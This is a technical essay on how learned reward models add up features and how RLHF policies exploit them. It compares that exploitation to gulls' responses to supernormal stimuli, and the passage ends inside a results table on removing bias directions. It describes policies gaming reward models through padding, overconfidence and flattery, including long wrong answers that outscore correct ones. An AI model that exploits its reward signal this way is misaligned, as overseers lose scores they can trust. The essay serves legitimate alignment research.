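# Additive feature scoring in learned reward models and its exploitation along single features

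## Reward models, supernormal stimuli and the argument that links them

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a language model's response and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how good people would find the response. Developers train it on judgements, by people or by another AI system, of which of two responses is better. The reward model then takes the judges' place while developers train the language model, which researchers in this setting call the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

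Policies trained this way tend to write overly long answers with unnecessary headings and bullet points, sound more certain than they should, and flatter the person asking. This looks similar to what ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call a response to a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object the response serves. The usual example is a herring gull that retrieves an oversized, heavily speckled dummy egg more readily than a real one.

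The exploitation of reward models resembles gulls' responses to supernormal stimuli, but the resemblance could easily be superficial. To tell whether the same thing is happening in both, we need to know how a reward model produces a score, what the gull experiments showed, and which claims about reward models would have to be true.

### How the score comes about

The last step inside a reward model is simple. The network turns the text into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state h, and a linear layer called the reward head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a paper on software for looking inside reward models, writes this step as r = w · h + b, where w is the vector of weights and b a constant. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two open models that Nadaf examined, h has 4,096 entries. (Some reward models are less tidy.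 The other one, ArmoRM, scores 19 objectives separately and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt.)

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding two weighted features. The first is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and has a weight of 2. The second is the answer's length in hundreds of words, and has a weight of 0.5. A correct 300-word answer, A, then scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, while a correct 200-word answer, B, scores 2 + 1 = 3.0.

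The weights come from comparisons. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that the judge chose, and fit the model with a formula that statisticians devised in the 1950s to get ratings out of paired contests. This Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a gap of 0.5 makes P equal to 0.62. The training loss is −log P for whichever response the judge actually chose. If that was A, the loss is 0.47. Widen the gap to 2, and P rises to 0.88 while the loss falls to 0.13. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and no gap is ever wide enough to bring the loss to zero.

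It's worth following one training step through. The step shifts the weights in proportion to (1 − P)(h_A − h_B), the hidden state of the winner minus that of the loser. Here that comes to 0.38 × (0, 1). Both answers are correct, so the weight on correctness stays where it is, and the weight on length takes the whole push. Perhaps the judge picked A for a helpful example that happened to take up the extra hundred words. The invented model has no entry for helpful examples, so the credit goes to length, which in this case is a spurious feature: it goes with quality in the data without being what made the answer good. (In a real reward model the layers below the head usually train at the same time, so the network can form new features as well as reweight the ones it has.)

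### Optimising against the score

Once the reward model is fixed, developers have two common ways to get high-scoring text out of a language model.

The first is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become likelier. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift into text that scores well and reads like nothing a person would write, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is the language model as it stood before reward optimisation began. What the policy maximises is then the average of

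r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π and π_ref the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to y, and β the price of straying. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, hence "KL penalty". Suppose that the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to write a certain response, and that β is 0.1. The penalty on that response is 0.23. In the invented model an extra hundred words earn 0.5, so if a tenfold shift in probability is what it takes to get them, they pay for themselves twice over.

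Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. The developer draws n responses to the prompt from the reference policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n optimizes the score more strongly, but the procedure can make any given response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes a 1,500-word answer to a simple question once in a million tries, best-of-16 will almost never return one. Reinforcement learning can make such an answer likely, because each round of updates starts from the policy produced by the previous round.

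### Gulls, eggs and cues that add up

Ethologists described a form of additive scoring long before reward models existed. In 1940 Alfred Seitz, who studied how cichlid fish react to dummies of other fish, proposed what became known as the rule of heterogeneous summation. Under this rule, each cue contributes its own amount to a response, and the total determines how strong the response is. A surplus of one cue can therefore make up for the lack of another. Leong (1969), in *The quantitative effect of releasers on the attack readiness of the fish Haplochromis burtoni*, later measured such effects. A black bar on a dummy's head made the fish attack more, orange patches on its flank made them attack less, and the effect of both markings together was close to the sum of their separate effects.

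The best-known experiments on supernormal stimuli used gull chicks. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly modified, and recorded how the pecking changed. According to *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), the chicks in this 1950 work responded most strongly to a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which looked nothing like a gull. In the 1980s, other researchers tested the head's cues separately (colour and shape of the bill, markings, movement). Ross-Smith interprets their results as heterogeneous summation, meaning that the responses to the separate components added up to the response to the complete model.

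Tinbergen also varied the colour of the patch on the bill. The original data from that experiment didn't show that chicks prefer red, though textbooks cite it as proof that they do. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point this out in *Tinbergen revisited*, the report of their replication. The problem doesn't affect the red rod result, but it's a reason to be careful with numbers that many textbooks have repeated.

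Exaggeration does not work on every cue. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* varied the size of the spot on a dummy head within its natural range and found a strong effect on begging. In a similar experiment by Ross-Smith, lesser black-backed gull chicks pecked less at small spots than at medium ones, but no more at large spots than at medium ones. Their response to spot size had levelled off within the natural range.

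Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that chicks peck harder at a striped rod than at their mother because the rod resembles a bill seen from below, where the red patch looks stretched. Ross-Smith tested this and found little support for it. She found some evidence that chicks have an inborn preference for thin, red, striped food, and she could not rule out that their preference for the rod is a by-product of their nervous system, with no purpose. The by-product explanation would carry over most easily to reward models, because nobody wants a reward model to give high scores to padding, and if it does, the reason is how it extrapolates.

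The work on eggs is bigger and, for additivity, more useful. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, led a group from Groningen that studied herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to *L'univers du goéland argenté*. They made about two hundred fake eggs, by the count in the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, and tried them out in a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. In a typical test two dummies lay on the rim of the nest, and the gull showed its preference by the one it rolled back in. Delius (1984), in a review of Baerends and Drent's *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*, gives the main results:

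- Dummies ran from half to twice the normal linear size, and the chance of retrieval rose with size. On top of this there was a weaker preference for the normal size, which the Groningen group put down to fear of the largest dummies.
- The order of preference for background colour was green, brown, yellow, blue, red, although brown is close to the most common colour of real eggs.
- Lighter backgrounds, darker speckling, and more and smaller speckles all helped.
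- When size, shape, colour and speckling varied at once, each seemed to contribute additively.

A dummy that combined the favoured values, with normal proportions, a green background, dense dark speckles and half as much again in size, clearly beat real eggs. (The university's popular account says that the gulls cared little about colour or dots. Delius, who was reviewing the monograph itself, is the better guide.)

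Delius objected that the test protocols looked rather arbitrary and that the monograph didn't adequately explain why the standard dummies, meant to copy natural eggs, worked less well than the eggs themselves. The second objection has some merit, because if the gull had responded only to features that the researchers could name and paint, a good copy should have worked as well as the original.

There is also evidence against summation as a general rule. Rowe (1999), in *Receiver psychology and the evolution of multicomponent signals*, reviewed experiments on signals with several parts and concluded that animals often perceive cues within one sense as a single configural stimulus, as when two tones become one noise. People detect a line drawing of a face more readily than the same features rearranged. Toads, the standard counterexample in ethology, tell prey from threat by how a shape is oriented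 relative to its direction of movement. The herring gull's response to eggs is a decent example of an additive response, but nervous systems and neural networks don't have to work that way.

### Peak shift

Peak shift is a closer precedent for reward models than a gull's preference among eggs. Psychologists observe peak shift after training an animal to tell two stimuli apart, and a reward model also learns its preferences, in its case from recorded comparisons. The gull's preference is mostly inherited, and nobody has a record of the comparisons that shaped it.

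In the basic experiment, a pigeon gets food for pecking at a key lit in one colour (the positive stimulus, S+) and nothing for pecking when the key shows a similar colour (the negative stimulus, S−). The experimenter then offers a range of colours and counts pecks. The pigeon pecks most at a colour beyond S+, on the side away from S−, rather than at S+ itself. In H. M. Hanson's classic 1959 study, S+ was a light of 550 nanometres. Ghirlanda and Enquist replot his data in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* and point out that the peak moved further the closer S− lay to S+. Pigeons trained on S+ alone showed no shift. In *Stimulus generalization*, Stevenson (1966) trained 24 pigeons with an S+ of 550 nanometres and an S− of 574, and got peaks at 538 and 544. The colour that drew the fewest pecks also shifted, from 574 to 586.

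Livesey and McLaren (2009) trace the standard explanation to Kenneth Spence in 1937. Reward builds up a hump of excitation centred on S+, non-reward builds up a hump of inhibition centred on S−, and the animal responds to excitation minus inhibition. Excitation is flat at its peak at S+, while inhibition is still falling with distance from S−. A small step from S+ away from S− therefore loses almost no excitation but reduces inhibition, so the net response rises. *When time matters* explains that, by the same reasoning, the effects of negative stimuli on both sides of S+ should cancel out and leave the peak where it was. Applied to reward models, this implies that a model should learn to prefer longer answers from preference data in which the loser is usually the shorter answer, but not from data in which answers lose for being too long about as often as for being too short.

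Ghirlanda and Enquist thought that Spence's theory assumed too much, in particular the bell shape of the two humps, which can't produce the steadily rising responses that animals show to louder sounds. Their own proposal starts from the sense organs. A stimulus s is a list of receptor activations, and the strength of the response to it goes up with

d(s) = s · s⁺ − s · s⁻,

the overlap of s with the positive stimulus minus its overlap with the negative one. This is the same thing as s · (s⁺ − s⁻), a linear score whose weight vector points from the loser to the winner. The training step of the invented reward model moved the weights along exactly that vector. Start a reward head at zero, hold the layers below it fixed and take one step on one Bradley-Terry pair, and the score of any new response h comes out proportional to h · h_A − h · h_B, which is Ghirlanda and Enquist's formula with hidden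 states in place of receptors. With many pairs the weight vector becomes a weighted sum of such differences.

The formula has a consequence for exaggeration. Draw a straight line from s⁻ through s⁺ and keep going. The index d rises all the way and never turns down, so on this account any stimulus further out along the line counts as supernormal. Then why do pigeons have a peak at all? Because wavelength isn't a straight line in the space of receptor activations. Each receptor responds most to its own favoured wavelength, so a change of colour takes activity away from some receptors and gives it to others, and a colour far enough from S+ hardly overlaps with it. Loudness and brightness are different, since more of either drives the receptors harder. When Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, surveyed the experiments, the results mostly fell into these two shapes.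 On dimensions of intensity responding often climbed steadily, and some novel stimuli did considerably better than familiar ones. Where the stimulation was only rearranged, responding peaked close to what the animal knew. (The split isn't perfect. Pigeons tested over a wide enough range of brightness have shown peaks too.)

How a reward model scores extreme values of a feature such as length depends largely on how the network encodes that feature. If longer responses lie further along one fixed direction of the hidden state, length behaves like loudness, and the score keeps rising as responses get longer. Length behaves more like colour if very long responses activate different parts of the hidden state from moderately long ones, in which case the reward for length fades somewhere beyond the range of the training data. We can't tell from the animal experiments which encoding a reward model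 uses.

In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) taught human volunteers to sort patterns of coloured circles into two categories that differed slightly in both hue and size. Volunteers who could apply a simple rule throughout the test, such as "the bluer ones belong here", did best on the most extreme patterns. Those whose rule was useful on only half of the trials showed a peak shift like that seen in animals. A steadily rising curve is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism, because either a learned rule or a sum of features can produce one. The subtraction in Spence's theory is also open to doubt. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, a model that multiplied the two gradients fitted the shifts of trained ants better than one that added them.

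Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. Ross-Smith reports a milder view, that the two lie on a continuum and differ in how much they depend on learning. Either view is enough for the argument here, which relies only on their shared structure, in which a response fitted to a contrast gets stronger when something exaggerates that contrast.

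### Four tests

The word "supernormal" is only useful if some exploits of a reward model fail to earn it. Four tests separate the ones that do:

1. The score rises with the feature when the rest of the response stays fixed.
2. The exaggerated response outscores the best ordinary response to the same prompt.
3. The feature lies beyond the training range, meaning the values that occur in the preference data.
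4. True quality does not follow the score upwards.

The red rod does well on these tests. Chicks respond to its colour and shape, they peck it more than a parent's bill, no parent ever had such a bill, and it brings no food. Testing whether a stimulus lies outside the range that shaped the preference is easier with reward models than with gulls. Anyone who holds the preference data can look up the longest response in it, whereas the range of eggs and bills that shaped a gull's ancestors is guesswork. The test of quality is harder because it requires a judge who is independent of the reward model. If that judge finds the long answer better, there was no exploit.

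An ordinary bias meets only the condition that the score rises with a feature when everything else is held fixed. In the invented model, answer A outscores the equally correct answer B because A is a hundred words longer. This flaw may matter for ranking models or filtering data, but A's 300 words are a normal length and nothing about it is exaggerated. Finding that a reward model favours length, bullet points or confident wording shows only an ordinary bias. Testing for a supernormal stimulus requires increasing the feature beyond the range in the preference data and comparing the result with a good normal answer.

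Adversarial strings differ from supernormal stimuli in another way. Search algorithms can find sequences of tokens that are meaningless to a reader but that a reward model scores highly. Such a string may outscore every sensible answer, and it certainly lies outside the data and has no quality. But it isn't comparable to a gull's giant egg, because it doesn't exaggerate any feature of text that one could keep increasing to raise the score.

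Some cases are hard to classify. A response might have a number of headings, a length and an amount of praise for the user that are each common in the preference data but never occur there together. Each feature is within the training range, so by these tests the response isn't supernormal, even if the reward model badly overrates the response.

### The argument

Put as premises, the case for the comparison runs as follows:

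1. A reward model adds up features: what each one contributes to the score does not depend on the others.
2. At least one cheap feature, which the policy can change a great deal with little departure from the reference policy, has a positive weight of its own.
3. That weight persists beyond the training range.
4. Optimisation moves the policy most along the cheap feature.

So the policy exaggerates the cheap feature, beyond anything in the preference data and whether or not it makes responses better.

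The invented model satisfies the first three conditions by construction. A wrong answer of 800 words scores 0 for correctness and 4 for length, which beats the 3.5 total for a correct answer of 300 words. If the policy can also produce a long answer more easily than a correct one, as it surely can on a hard question, reinforcement learning will find the long wrong answer before the correct one.

Each premise could be false of real reward models, and the consequences would differ. If features interact, so that length raises the score only when the added text is relevant, then padding stops working even though length still has a positive weight on average. If a feature's weight fades outside the training range, the policy would push the feature to the edge of that range and stop there, which would be undesirable but not very supernormal. And if no easily produced feature has a weight of its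 own, the policy has to raise its score some other way, possibly by producing better responses.

The premise about optimisation has a counterpart in nature, but not in the dummy experiments, where the ethologist carved and painted the exaggerated object. Ross-Smith cites the cuckoo chick, whose large, colourful gape and intense begging calls stimulate its foster parents more than their own young do, though she notes that this case is disputed. She also cites simulations with simple neural networks in which a bias in the receiver drives the evolution of the signal. The policy similarly changes, over many rounds, towards whatever its receiver, the reward model, responds to most. Ross-Smith also thinks there may be a limit on how stimulating the marks on a parent's bill can usefully become, since too much pecking would use up the chick's energy. In RLHF the developer has to supply the restraint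 by adding a KL penalty. This penalises departure from the reference policy, so it has the least effect on features that the policy can change without departing far from it.

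## In what sense a reward model adds up features

Whether a reward model adds up features depends on what counts as a feature. It does so by construction if features are directions in the hidden state, because the reward head takes a weighted sum of that state. But it may well not add up properties of the text, such as length or correctness. The argument that a policy can exploit single features relies on the model adding up text properties, because a policy can change only the text.

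After a small change to the invented reward model, only one of the two versions is true. The hidden state gets a third entry, which the layers below the head compute by multiplying length by correctness, and the weight of 0.5 moves from plain length to this new entry. The head still only multiplies and adds. But padding an answer with a hundred extra words now adds 0.5 to the score if the answer is correct and nothing if it is wrong. The score is still additive in the entries of the hidden state, but it is configural in the features of the text, meaning that what length contributes depends on whether the answer is correct. A real reward model has dozens of layers below its head, which can compute products like this one or far more complex functions.

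### Splitting the score by layer

Reward models are usually transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, and a transformer's layers work on a running total. The total starts as an encoding of a token. Each layer computes two vectors from it and adds them in, one from an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small network called an MLP, which processes what has arrived. After 32 layers the total for the last token is

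h = h_embed + (attn₁ + mlp₁) + … + (attn₃₂ + mlp₃₂).

Multiplying a sum by w is the same as multiplying each part by w and adding the results, so the score splits into 65 contributions and a constant. When Nadaf applied this split to Skywork, the last MLP's contribution was among the ten largest in at least 198 of 200 preference pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way up the network.

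Nadaf used activation patching to test whether the components with the largest contributions matter most. Patching replaces one component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, reruns the rest of the network and measures how far the score moves. The two measures would match if the components didn't influence each other, but they differed widely. On one helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP moved the score by 30.31. Over all 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM.

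Nadaf's explanation is that the network has redundant parallel paths, which make up for a late MLP when its output changes. This can't be right for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation and the head come after it. The likelier cause is how the software lines up two responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position until the shorter response runs out. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its original MLP output, and the head computes the score from that token alone. Patching a late layer would then do very little, however much the layer contributes. The averages also come from only three preference pairs per model, one for each category, and the individual correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125. Early layers affect what later layers compute, so the 65 contributions are not independent, but these correlations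 are poor evidence of how strongly they depend on each other.

### Splitting the score by learned feature

Nobody can say what "the output of the 30th MLP" means in terms of text. A sparse autoencoder offers parts that people can sometimes name. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few ingredients. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of activations f, and a common version keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder has one stored direction d_i for each activation and adds them up in proportion:

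h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant.

Since only a few activations are non-zero for any given text, each direction tends to represent something recognisable. Applying the reward head to both sides shows that feature i contributes f_i × (w · d_i), its activation times a fixed weight. The split is approximate because the rebuilt hidden state does not exactly match the original. Nadaf's software includes this method, but Nadaf lists running it on a reward model as future work.

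In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of reward models they had built from small Llama models and safety-related preference data. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. To find the features relevant to safety, they compared activations on chosen and rejected responses, then had GPT-4o rate the features that differed most. The top-ranked feature activated on harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. However, they took the activations from three quarters of the way up the network. The remaining layers can combine the features in any way before the head computes a score, so no feature has a fixed weight.

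One way round this is to remove the layers between the features and the score. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM. They cut a language model in half, placed the encoder of a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and attached the reward head directly to the encoder's activations. They froze the encoder and trained the head and the layers below the encoder on ordinary preference pairs. With a hidden state of 4,096 entries, their settings give 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any response. The score is exactly the sum of each activation times its weight. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as calculations and programming and another as ethical considerations, while features for offensive language and harmful advice had negative weights.

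The additive form doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the best response, the largest SARM scored 73.6, against 71.8 for a Skywork model built on a Llama model of the same size. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the encoder.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety prompts went up and other scores hardly moved. This shows that the feature is active mainly where its label suggests. It is not strong evidence that features are separable, because changing a feature's weight cannot affect the score of a response in which that feature is inactive.

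Even SARM is not necessarily additive in text features. Only 192 features can count towards the score, so padding that activates some features can push another below the cut-off and remove its contribution. The features are also computed by half a transformer, so a single feature could combine several properties of the text. If one feature became active only for long passages that answer the question, it would enter the sum as a single term, but the effect of length on the score would still depend on whether the passage answered the question.

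### What the final normalisation does

Llama-based reward models have one more step between the last layer and the head. It divides the running total x by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which proposed the operation, notes that the division puts every vector on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of entries, d. The gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid whose shape depends on nothing else, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. (Nadaf's split by layer leaves this step out, so the contributions match the score only after a rescaling that differs from one response to the next.)

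To see what this does to the score, fold the gains into the weights and call the result w′. Then

r = √d × |w′| × cos θ + b,

where θ is the angle between x and w′. With 4,096 entries, √d is 64, so no text whatsoever can score above b + 64|w′|. Making x longer achieves nothing, and only its direction matters.

This means that increasing x along one direction reduces the contributions of the others. Suppose x has two entries, 3 for correctness and 4 for length, and is rescaled to norm 1 for simplicity. The entries become 0.6 and 0.8, and weights of 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. If the length entry doubles to 8, the rescaled entries are 0.35 and 0.94, and the score falls to 0.70 + 0.47 = 1.17. The answer is as correct as before, but correctness contributes 0.70 instead of 1.2 because the larger length entry increases the norm by which both entries are divided.

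Real hidden states have thousands of other entries, so a push along one direction takes longer to crowd out the rest. How much longer follows from the formula. Add α times a unit vector v to x, with v at right angles to x and both pointing partly along w′. The score climbs until

α / |x| = cos(v, w′) / cos(x, w′),

and declines after that. If the cosines were 0.34 for v and 0.1 for x, the peak would come when the push was 3.4 times as long as the hidden state itself. Normalisation therefore makes every direction behave a little more like colour, and less like loudness, in Ghirlanda and Enquist's survey. But the peak may lie far beyond anything that a policy can bring about by writing, in which case the upper limit on the score is real and irrelevant.

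### Straight lines that any direction would produce

Nadaf's dose-response curves look like the most direct evidence of additive scoring. Nadaf took pairs of texts with more or less of some property, averaged the differences between their hidden states and scaled the result to length 1. Nadaf then added between −2 and 2 times this vector to the last token's hidden state and measured how the score changed. On Skywork the curves were straight lines. Nadaf took a straight line as a strong sign that the network represents the concept, at least locally, as a linear direction. The steepest line was for agreement, which raised the score by 1.002 per unit and whose direction has a cosine of 0.340 with w.

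Dividing each slope by its cosine suggests a duller explanation:

| Direction | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The ratio is nearly constant. By default the software adds the vector at the final layer, where only the normalisation and the head remain. If you add α times a unit vector to the input of a linear function, the output changes by α × |w| × cosine, which is a straight line with a slope proportional to the cosine. A small push before the normalisation gives almost the same thing. A random direction would have produced a straight line too, so the curves seem to restate the geometry of the head. To learn something about text features, Nadaf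 would have had to add the vectors at an early layer, or change the text. (On ArmoRM the slopes are roughly a hundredth as large and the ratio varies by a factor of two, but there w is only the average of 19 objectives' directions.)

It's also doubtful that the directions correspond to the text features they are named after. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions raise the score, presumably because they share some other component. Nadaf also compared actual texts. On Skywork, longer, more confident and more flattering versions scored lower than their plain counterparts, although the verbosity, confidence and agreement directions all raise the score. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. This may be right, but Nadaf used three pairs of texts for length, two each for confidence, formatting and flattery, and one for repetition,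 and warns that samples this small give only a rough indication.

### A test for text features

Four responses to one prompt would be enough to settle whether a reward model adds up length and correctness: short and correct, long and correct, short and wrong, and long and wrong. The scores below are from the invented model, with short responses of 200 words and long ones of 800. "Configural" is the variant in which length counts only if the answer is correct.

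| | Additive, short | Additive, long | Configural, short | Configural, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction term is the effect of length on correct answers minus its effect on wrong ones. For the additive model it is (6 − 3) − (4 − 1) = 0, and for the configural model it is (6 − 3) − (0 − 0) = 3. Both models give correct answers the same scores, so correct answers alone can't distinguish them.

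*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes very close to running this test. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a short correct sentence a score of 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly in place of "superposition" got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. The example doesn't include a long correct sentence. An additive model would give it 4.67, and a clearly different score would reveal an interaction between correctness and length.

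Liu and colleagues' full benchmark contains 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and a wrong answer in each of three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting). But they report how often the correct answer scores higher, not by how much. When the wrong answer had the more favourable style, even leading reward models of the time picked the correct one in only 46.6% of cases. Anyone with the benchmark and an open reward model could compute the interaction terms in an afternoon, with some allowance for mismatched lengths, because detailed answers to chat prompts average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong.

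Nobody seems to have published such a test of text features for a language reward model. Most work on biases estimates the effect of one feature at a time. *RATE* (2024), for instance, estimates the average effect of attributes such as length on several leading reward models. An average effect of 1.5 could come from an effect of 1.5 in every answer, or from 3 in correct answers and 0 in wrong ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes interactions between genuine and spurious attributes in its mathematical model of the reward, but as an assumption behind a training method.

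In the nearest experiment, *PRISM* (2026) asked language models acting as judges to put more or less weight on two properties at once, in all four combinations, for 15 pairs of properties. The interactions were 0.30 times the typical size of the main effects with mildly worded instructions and 0.34 times with standard ones, so the effects of the instructions were not purely additive. This result describes how judges respond to instructions about properties and may not carry over to how reward models score the properties themselves. Outside language, *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a method that reward-model researchers could copy. It computed the learned reward over a grid of values for two features, with the other 13 held at their medians, and subtracted the best additive fit. Only the hyperbolic models it proposes left a visible pattern in the remainder.

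An interaction term can also appear even when two features don't really depend on each other. If the score flattens out near the top, as the normalisation could cause, length adds less to any answer that already scores well, whatever the reason. *PRISM* has the same problem, because its measurements can't distinguish a change in the weights from a nonlinear conversion of weights into scores. Testing each feature at more than two levels would help.

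A reward model can still be exploited through length even if length interacts a fair amount with other features. Exploitation only requires that added length raise the scores of bad answers, not that it raise every answer's score by the same amount. In the Schrödinger example, the extra clause raises the wrong sentence's score by 0.19 and puts it above the correct one, whatever the missing fourth score would have been.

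### Length curves and changing weights

A score can be additive without being linear. If a reward model adds a function of a response's length to a term for its correctness, the interaction between length and correctness is zero, even if the function is non-linear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models score length non-linearly, which is compatible with additive scoring. The paper's method, FiMi-RM, trains a small network to predict a reward model's score from the response's length alone. Its reward models used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, trained on 30,000 examples from Anthropic's preference data. The Qwen model had a strong length bias to begin with, agreeing with the human choice 81% of the time when the chosen response was longer and 57% when it was shorter.

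Zhao and colleagues found that the fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, then becomes noticeably flatter and in some cases dips slightly. If the curve reflects the effect of length itself, a policy gains little reward by padding past a couple of short paragraphs. But the curve comes from comparing different responses, and long responses differ from short ones in more than length. *RATE*, which compares each response with a counterfactual version of itself, found much smaller effects of length than a naive comparison between responses did. So the steep part of the curve may partly reflect that very short answers are bad, and the flat part may mix a reward for length with a penalty for rambling. The curve contradicts linear scoring of length in these models but doesn't show whether length and correctness interact.

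In ArmoRM the weights themselves change, though only from prompt to prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gave each of its 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity, a linear head. Most of these scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple λ of the verbosity score from each, choosing λ so that the correlation with verbosity disappeared on a reference dataset. A gating network then looks only at the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative coefficients g that sum to 1. The final score is

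R = g₁(r₁ − λ₁r_verbose) + … + g₁₉(r₁₉ − λ₁₉r_verbose).

The gate can thus give safety a large coefficient for a prompt that invites unsafe answers and a small one for a maths problem. Across prompts, this is a kind of configural scoring, because the effect of a safe tone on the score depends on the question. For any single prompt, the coefficients are constants, and the whole expression reduces to one weight vector times h. The same weights therefore apply to a long wrong answer and a short correct answer to the same question, so only the layers that compute h, not the gate, could make length count only when the answer is right.

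## Which biases lie along a single direction inside reward models

A policy can exploit an easily produced feature in isolation only if the reward model gives that feature its own positive weight. A correlation between the feature and the score can't establish this. A more direct test is to look for the feature's direction in the hidden state, remove it, and check whether the bias disappears while the reward model's other judgements remain intact.

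### Finding a direction and deleting it

The simplest way to find a direction is a difference-of-means probe, the method behind Nadaf's directions for verbosity and agreement. Average the final hidden states of responses that have a text feature, subtract the average for otherwise similar responses that lack it, and rescale the result to get a unit vector p. Null-space projection then deletes the part of any hidden state that lies along p,

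h_null = h − (p · h)p,

and the reward head scores h_null instead of h.

The invented reward model gives correctness a weight of 2 and length, in hundreds of words, a weight of 0.5. A probe can be built from two correct answers, one of 800 words and one of 200. Their difference is (1, 8) − (1, 2) = (0, 6), which normalizes to p = (0, 1), so the projection sets the length entry to zero. Every correct answer then scores 2 and every wrong answer scores 0, including the 800-word wrong answer that used to score 4.

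Now build the probe carelessly. The long answers are 80 words longer than the short ones on average, but they are also correct 90% of the time, against 30% for the short ones. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. Projecting it out changes every score exactly as if the head's weights had become

w − (w · p)p = (2, 0.5) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.04, −0.78).

Correctness has lost almost half its weight, and length now counts against an answer.

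For any linear head, deleting a direction p from the hidden state has the same effect on the reward as removing p from the head's weights. Developers can vary the strength of the deletion by multiplying the deleted part by a factor α, which leaves the head with (1 − α) times its original weight along p. An α of 0.5 halves the weight, 1 removes it, and 2 reverses its sign. To delete several directions, they first make the directions perpendicular, so that the projection doesn't delete any overlap twice.

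On the responses used to build the probe, full projection reduces the average score gap between those with the feature and those without it to exactly zero. The difference between the two groups' average activations lies entirely along p, so this happens for any feature, however the network encodes it, and isn't evidence that a bias lies along a single direction. The evidence comes from how the edited model does on new responses, on individual pairs, and on the judgements that the projection was meant to leave alone.

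### Length, hedging and position

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) ran this test on five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and are built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The other two are a Llama-based model from AllenAI and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

The length test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A small Llama model wrote correct solutions averaging 171 words and incorrect ones averaging 184, then padded the correct ones to an average of 477. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after projection.

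| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
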